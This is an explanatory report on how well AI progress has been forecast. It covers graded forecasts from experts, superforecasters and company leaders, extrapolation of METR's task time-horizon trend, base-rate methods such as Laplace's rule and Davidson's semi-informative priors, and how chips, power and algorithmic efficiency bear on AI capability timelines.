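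Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

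### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts made from early 2025 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that when they promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have worked well.

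Some of the forecasts were Todd's own, and others came from superforecasters or from the typical member of a forecasting panel:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
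| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems. Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters on both. The evaluator METR measures the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right in October.

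Todd's miss of 62 percentage points on FrontierMath is easier to interpret as an error in timing. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025, so it passed the 32% that Todd had forecast at least a year early. Todd forecast 97% for 2030, and AI came close to that more than three years early.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the older one, which is shrinkage, and this time the faster trend continued. The other mistake was to think of scores in points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 10% after another year and a half, whereas continued doubling gives 32%. (The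 doubling has to slow down eventually, because no score can exceed 100%.)

Todd is not a neutral judge, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. But panel organisers set several of the questions in advance, and the misses include Todd's own forecasts. Todd also says that one forecast, of $225 billion in yearly revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

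### The expert panel

The panel Todd joined, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a three-year Forecasting Research Institute project that regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly all of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were warning of. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

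The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution holds up, the 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but this doesn't reflect how early the event came. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, and most of the experts probably thought the later years more likely. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027.

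Later waves of the panel covered narrower subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* introduces the fourth, on AI's effect on AI research. In the fifth, panelists were asked when AI would overtake superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the published summary omitted important qualifications that were in the full report. Good Judgment promotes superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the answer.

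In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented the eighth wave of a panel survey, the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025. Asking the same panel the same question again shows how its views change more clearly than occasional surveys of different people can.

Questions about AI's broad effects are harder to score than test results, because somebody has to judge the outcome. For one such question, the panel asked its members to predict what other people would later conclude. Readers noticed that the Institute had published these predictions as probabilities of the outcome itself, and the Institute revised the report and its introductory post, *Introducing LEAP*.

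### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals in several years since 2016. The main question asks when machines will be able to outperform humans at every task without help. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives the date from 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the later ones:

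| Survey | Respondents | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |

Researchers' forecast date for advanced AI barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years closer in a single year. AI Impacts summarises the 2024 survey of 1,580 respondents as showing advanced AI "sooner than we thought". Good forecasts should be about as likely to move later as earlier, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should revise now. Dates that keep moving closer suggest that researchers reacted too slowly, though four surveys are too few to be sure.

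The single date also depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The wording of the question matters even more. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave an even chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116, 69 years later than their date for machines outperforming humans at every task. The dates should be close together, because occupations are made up of tasks and both questions are about what will be possible, not what employers will adopt. The gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may include too many researchers who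 are optimistic about their field.

In an older survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom (2016), *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050, which is earlier than in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. But the older survey used a different definition and different respondents, so the comparison doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic before 2016.

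The most striking miss was in mathematics. According to Todd, the median researcher in December 2024 expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium problems. AI seems to have done it in less than two years.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Ten years later, radiologists are still at work. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted his forecast about jobs was wrong, and that AI has made workers more productive without eliminating their jobs.

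That forecast is one of 11 on a website that grades well-known predictions about AI. In September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted five as settled, and of those only the forecast of a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included forecasts from company leaders that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human and join the workforce as agents.

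This is compatible with Todd's finding that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, because the website and Todd use different standards. A forecast that comes true six months late counts as a failure on the website but as a near miss for Todd. The website also sets out to record the loudest predictions, which are likely to be bold.

The best-documented forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's writers, found in February 2026 that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so what took a year in the scenario had taken about 18 months. They raised their estimate to about 75% in July. The result depends on how they combine the predictions. In February, counting each prediction equally instead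 of grouping them by type gave an average pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

Even this scenario underestimated AI revenue. Todd points out that it gave the largest AI company a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. The scenario described what its writers considered the single most likely course of events, which was earlier than their median forecast, so events could fall somewhat behind it and still be no slower than they expected.

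In November 2026 the writers moved their dates earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. If that is right, they calculate, AI was speeding up research about five months ahead of the scenario, which had looked too fast in February. They all now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

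AI sceptics have also made forecasts that failed. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a prominent critic of AI, called Meta a dying company. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026. In 2022, Luu reviewed forecasts by well-known futurists and found that they were generally wrong too.

### Were forecasters too slow about everything?

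Forecasters most clearly underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, which depend only on what AI can do. Their record on AI's wider effects is more mixed. By the end of 2025, modestly more work involved AI than most of them had expected. But most, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd judges that they were right.

A forecast about jobs depends on more events than a forecast about a test score. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI can read scans as well as a radiologist within five years, a 60% chance that hospitals then adopt it widely, and a 40% chance that they then employ fewer radiologists. The chance of all three is about 19%, so a forecaster who is right about the technology can still be wrong by many years about the jobs.

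The timing of the scoring also exaggerates how much forecasters underestimate AI progress. Test records only go up, so a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low as early as 2026, but it can't be proved too high until 2030. This bias, also found on the platforms, affects several of the misses above. It does not affect forecasts for dates that have already passed, and those for AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament were also mostly too low. The underestimate is therefore real, but its size is uncertain until the later dates arrive.

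The tournament's results cover about three years and Todd's comparison covers a year and a half, so both are mostly evidence about the near end of the two-to-ten-year range. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

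Until long-range forecasts can be scored, short-range accuracy is one possible guide to which forecasters to trust. In Tetlock's study, the nuclear experts outperformed the non-experts at five years and still did at 25. But in the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-range questions were no more likely than others to hold any particular view of the risks by 2100, so their short-range scores don't show whether the more worried or the less worried forecasters are right.

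## What do trends and base rates say about when AI capabilities will arrive?

If the best-known trend in AI continues, AI will become able to do software tasks that take a skilled person a working month between September 2027 and June 2028. A simple base rate, based on 70 years without human-level AI, gives a 12% chance that someone will build it in the next ten years. The two forecasts are about different achievements, so both could be reasonable, but a forecaster who relied only on the first would think powerful AI was likely much sooner than one who relied only on the second.

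### How METR measures a time horizon

The evaluator METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a 50% success rate. It measures ability and is unrelated to a forecast horizon. It also differs from how long the model works, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

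Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks that take people between one second and 30 hours. For most tasks, METR had professionals try them and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. To each model's results, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

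Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. Models typically reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If the ratio for o3 was five, then on this curve it had an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour one.

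A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can have different chances on individual tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the doubling time has changed

GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since then, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. But o3 was well above the trend line, so they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

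Later estimates also pointed to faster growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and 2025. After METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, put growth at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported the same doubling time in November 2026, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

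| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 143 days (4.7 months) |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days (6.1 months) |
| ryan_greenblatt | 2025 | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| *METR Time Horizons* | Recent models, early 2026 | 3.6 months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | Recent models, November 2026 | 3.6 months |

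The two figures for 2024 differ by six weeks, which shows how uncertain a rate estimated from a single year is. Kwa and colleagues had only seven leading models from 2024 and early 2025, and they put little confidence in the shorter trend.

That shorter trend has nevertheless done better so far. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, doubling every 207 days gives 13 hours by late November 2026, and doubling every 143 days gives 31 hours. The reported 27 hours is much closer to the second, though this is a rough test because METR changed its tasks in between. Taken at face value, the rise from 110 minutes to 27 hours is a doubling about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months METR now reports.

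*METR Time Horizons* also predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Extrapolating from 27 hours

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times 27 hours, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings. The table shows how long this target and two longer ones would take at the latest doubling time and at the older one.

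| Target | Doublings needed | Months if doubling takes 3.6 | Months if doubling takes 7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | 43 | 21 |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 | 81 | 39 |

Counting from November 2026, AI would reach tasks that take a person a working year in about October 2028 at the faster rate and July 2030 at the slower one. Each further doubling of task length widens the gap between the two forecasts by 3.4 months. Errors in technology trend forecasts grow in the same way the further ahead they look.

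In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month was mid-2029, with an 80% range about two years wide. Extrapolating the faster rate now gives September 2027, earlier than that entire range. They had warned that the range left out most of their uncertainty, which came from possible future changes in the trend and the difference between test tasks and real ones.

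Requiring higher reliability also makes the dates later. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, reaching any target with 80% success takes 2.3 more doublings than reaching it with 50% success. That adds about 8 months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. Many jobs need far more than 80% reliability, but METR doesn't have enough tasks to measure horizons at 99%.

### How well can anyone measure a long horizon?

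Only 14 of METR's original 170 tasks took people eight hours or longer. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised this to 31 out of 228. Within weeks, models were completing so many of them that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the new set as nearly saturated, and by May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. But the 95% range for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, the best public models had a horizon of 27 hours on METR's new tasks, so the original forecast no longer looks far off.

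Longer targets will be harder still to check. The human attempts behind the 2025 paper took 2,529 hours in total. A single attempt at a year-long task would take about 2,000 hours, and METR would need many such tasks. If AI reaches a one-year horizon in 2028, there may be no direct measurement of it.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people could move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all horizons by the same number doesn't change how fast they grow, but a factor of 2.3 would shift the forecast dates by four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. METR may also have given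 its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the doubling time, and the check could not rule this out.

Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. METR tries to supply such a scale by measuring tasks by how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this scale by using the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. This is mildly reassuring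 for extrapolation from 27 hours, though the data contain few tasks close to that long.

### Tasks that a computer can mark

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. Companies can train models on similar tasks by rewarding correct answers, so progress may be faster on such tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures, but all three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

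METR's November update also included tasks that need more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

AI models can improve about as fast on tasks they do poorly as on tasks they do well. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as changing conditions or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and reported similar exponential trends there with very different time horizons.

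If horizons double at the same rate everywhere, a field where they are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is two years at the faster rate and nearly four at the slower one. METR expects horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so knowing the date for software still leaves years of uncertainty about other work.

### What happens with real research tasks

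OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete without help the tasks that the company's researchers give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

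METR's curve would suggest a much higher average. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long should complete about 87% of three-hour tasks.

Differences in whose hours are counted could explain much of the gap. METR bases its times mostly on contractors who are new to a project. On a small set of real tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If OpenAI's two to four hours are for staff who know the code, the same tasks might take a newcomer 10 to 72 hours, and we would expect a model with a 27-hour horizon to complete roughly half of them. A "working month" on METR's scale could also be only a few days' work for an experienced employee.

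On the same curve, the rise from 23% to 46% would mean that the agents' horizon on this work more than tripled in seven months, doubling about every four months. So real research may be following METR's trend from a lower starting point. This estimate depends on the curve having the same shape for this work and on researchers giving the agents similar tasks in both months. If they assigned harder tasks as the agents improved, the horizon grew faster than estimated.

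In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reads the OpenAI data much more pessimistically. Naam estimated METR horizons from an index of benchmark scores and compared them with horizons for real work. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as similar ones from Google. OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

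These comparisons are a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. But because they use an 80% success level, they are sensitive to tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam also considers. People have completed most of METR's tasks, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to make a bad idea work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 25% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%.

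### Laplace's rule and 70 years without success

A base rate is hard to calculate for something that has never happened. The observed frequency is zero, but few people would conclude that the chance is zero too. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way round this, known as the rule of succession. After n trials with s successes, the chance of success in the next trial is:

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

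Laplace's rule of succession assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success and that, at the start, every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The resulting forecast is the same as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the first real trial.

Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has been a central aim from the beginning. If each year since then is a failed trial, there have been 70, and by Laplace's rule of succession the chance of achieving AGI next year is 1/72, or 1.4%.

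The chance of failure in every one of the next ten years is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/81, or 12%. This is a little less than ten times the first year's 1.4% because each further failure lowers the estimate for the following year.

The ten-year chance is 12% whether the 70 years without success are counted as 70 yearly trials or 840 monthly ones. The starting date matters much more. If serious efforts began only in 2000, there have been 26 yearly failures and the chance rises to 27%, and with a 2012 start it is 40%.

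The rule also gives absurd results for the early years. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Nobody who knew how hard other ambitious technologies had been to build should have accepted those odds. Today's 12% still reflects the starting assumption that produced them.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

At Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson studied when advanced AI might arrive. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he asked what someone should believe about when AGI would arrive if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much had gone into AI research and that AGI still didn't exist. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

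The main change was to replace Laplace's 50% for the first trial with a much lower figure. If the first-trial chance is 1/X, Davidson's preferred version gives this chance of success within the next k years, after n years of failure:

k ÷ (X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where X = 2. Davidson favoured an X between 100 and 1,000. With X = 300, the chance of success in the next ten years after 70 failures is 10/379, or 2.6%.

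With X = 300, the 70 failures lower the ten-year chance only from 3.2% to 2.6%. Someone who already expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it didn't arrive in the first 70 years. For the same reason, the starting date matters less than it does under Laplace's rule, and moving it to 2000 raises the 2.6% only to 3.0%. The answer depends mostly on X, which sets the first-trial chance, and Davidson called that chance the hardest input to pin down.

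Davidson also tried other definitions of a trial. Instead of a year, it could be a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest systems. Davidson expected both to grow rapidly, which meant that many more trials would take place in the following years. The table gives the resulting chances of AGI by 2036, as of 2021:

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
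|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined these by giving each definition a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible the remaining 10%, then adjusting the weights for the failures to build AGI so far. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036. Davidson set the weights by intuition and said that other people using the framework would get different answers.

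A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide to the report, argued that no clear event counts as the first trial, so it cannot have a sensible probability. Davidson's answer to this kind of objection was that the trials need not be literal and are a convenient way to describe a spread of beliefs about how much time, work or computing AGI will take. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it means the choice of X is mostly a judgement about how hard AGI is, which is what the forecaster set out to estimate.

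### What each method leaves out

The best argument for using a base rate is that extrapolating a trend ignores limits and breaks. METR's record covers seven years, and the fast growth has lasted less than three. Processor speeds rose quickly for more than seven years before they stalled. METR finds that an exponential fits its data better than an S-curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing. But an S-curve looks exponential until it starts to flatten, so the better fit is weak evidence that no limit is near.

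Even a partial slowdown would change the dates a lot. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months for one more year and then take a year to double, AI would reach a horizon of one working year after nearly four years instead of less than two. Kwa and colleagues thought that automating AI research would probably speed up the trend, while limits on computing power could slow it.

Extending the trend also doesn't show what horizon AGI requires. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon on software tasks, not when AGI would arrive. They chose one month partly because people in a new job begin to be useful after about a month. Someone who thinks AGI needs a horizon of a year, or of a whole career, can accept the same trend and expect AGI much later.

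The best argument for the trend is that the base rate ignores nearly everything known about present systems. Davidson's person in isolation would not know that AI can write working software, or that horizons have doubled more than 15 times since GPT-2. With the same inputs, the estimate would be the same even if AI still couldn't write a sentence. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

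Davidson intended the 8% as a starting point for people to update with other evidence. The update can be large, and people disagree about its size. Suppose today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds of 8 to 92 then become 80 to 92, and the chance rises from 8% to 47%. If they are only three times as likely, the chance rises to 21%.

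### The reference class problem

An event usually belongs to many reference classes with different frequencies, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Most reasonable choices of class give similar forecasts for July temperatures in Oxford, but not for the arrival of AGI.

Davidson considered several reference classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and developments that transform work and society. The first class suggests that success is fairly common, given enough time, while the second suggests that it is very rare. Even within Davidson's favoured range for X, the ten-year chance of success after 70 failures runs from 0.9% to 5.6%.

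A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced the work, noted that the same prior should apply to other technologies in these classes, such as mind reading and fully immersive virtual reality. Most people would give these technologies different chances because they know something about each field's progress. Using that knowledge makes the class more relevant but leaves fewer cases in it. The narrowest class, attempts to build AGI with language models as capable as today's, contains only the current attempt.

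A more optimistic forecaster could choose a different reference class, such as tests designed to be hard for AI. Kwa and colleagues observe that models are mastering such tests faster and faster, so the base rate of success within a few years would be high. But a test has to be practical to set and mark, and its designers often aim just beyond what current models can do. AGI may be harder to assess than a typical test and further beyond current models.

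Trend extrapolation also requires someone to decide which part of the past the future will resemble. Horizons double about every seven months if the trend is fitted to the whole period since 2019, but every 3.6 months if it is fitted only to the period since growth sped up. Both trends fit the data, and the choice between them moves the forecast date for a year-long task by 21 months.

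## Do chips, power, money and research effort help to predict AI capabilities?

Chips, power, money and research effort help to predict how much computing power AI companies will have over the next few years, and roughly where its growth could run into limits. They are much less useful for predicting when AI will gain a particular ability, because better training methods have contributed more to recent progress than extra computing power has, and nobody knows how much of either is needed for a given ability.

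### Sites, chips and spending to 2030

Seasonal forecasts draw on the ocean because it changes slowly and influences the weather. The nearest equivalents for AI are installed chips, data centres and power lines. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the IEA estimated that a data centre takes two to three years to build, while a new transmission line in an advanced economy takes four to eight. A forecast of how much computing power companies will have in 2028 can therefore start with the sites already under construction.

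*thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, on LessWrong, reasoned this way. It expected training runs to keep growing on trend until 2026, when companies were due to finish campuses drawing one gigawatt each, such as OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. A gigawatt can power about 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running them at 40% of full speed for 100 days gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ calculations, which is roughly the largest training run such a site could support. (Newer chips do more per watt, so the real ceiling is higher.)

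Further ahead, the ranges widen quickly. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Calculations in one training run |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
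| Delays in moving data between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was probably feasible, which is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Their estimates of the largest run that the power supply would allow span a factor of 100, or a little over three years of growth if training runs keep growing fourfold a year.

Projections of spending and of electricity use can also be hard to reconcile. In *Dylan Patel*, an interview with the chip analyst, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) put total AI capital spending at more than $10 trillion by the end of the decade. If a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, that would pay for 200 GW. But in 2025 the IEA's central projection was that the electricity use of all data centres would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, which is equivalent to only about 60 GW of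 extra continuous use. The two figures could be closer than they look, because some of the money will replace old chips and data centres don't always run at full power. The IEA may also have been too cautious, as it was about solar power. Its scenarios for 2035 ranged from 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours.

Unlike the ocean, investment also depends on plans that people can change. A half-built data centre will probably open, but spending in 2029 depends on revenue that companies have yet to earn. In October 2026 AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* relayed a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. Capacity forecasts are therefore most reliable for the two or three years that construction takes.

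### Better algorithms have outrun bigger computers

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Kaplan still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, since researchers need computers to test new algorithms.

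These figures are far below what the trend in training runs implied. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in early 2023, and fourfold growth a year from there gives nearly 4 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026. The trend describes the largest models, and some of Anthropic's may have used much more than 10²⁶. But a forecaster would have been wrong to assume that advancing the frontier required a training run as large as the trend implied.

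Outsiders often don't know the inputs even for existing models, whereas meteorologists can measure the temperature of the sea. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong page, Vladimir Nesov revised an estimate of the computing power behind one family of Claude models from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said AI companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

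In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated from outside the companies how much algorithms contribute to AI capabilities. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. They then compared how much computing power models released at different times needed to reach the same capability. They estimated that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, so a result that took 600 chips one year would take 100 the next.

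A small experiment found much slower progress than sixfold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient, which is a little less than a doubling each year. Sixfold yearly gains would have made it nearly 47,000 times as efficient over the same six years.

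Part of the difference comes from what the two studies cover. Patel and Han left out companies' secret methods and the later stages of training. Their models were also tiny, and some improvements work much better at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by only 10% in a small training run but fourfold in one 100,000 times larger. Even so, a forecaster who needs a growth rate for algorithms has to choose from a wide range of estimates.

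### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only make use of the intelligence that pretraining produces, so loss should be central to tracking progress. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record with this argument.

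Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed this record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, loss fell further in the nine months after that change than in the three years before it. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

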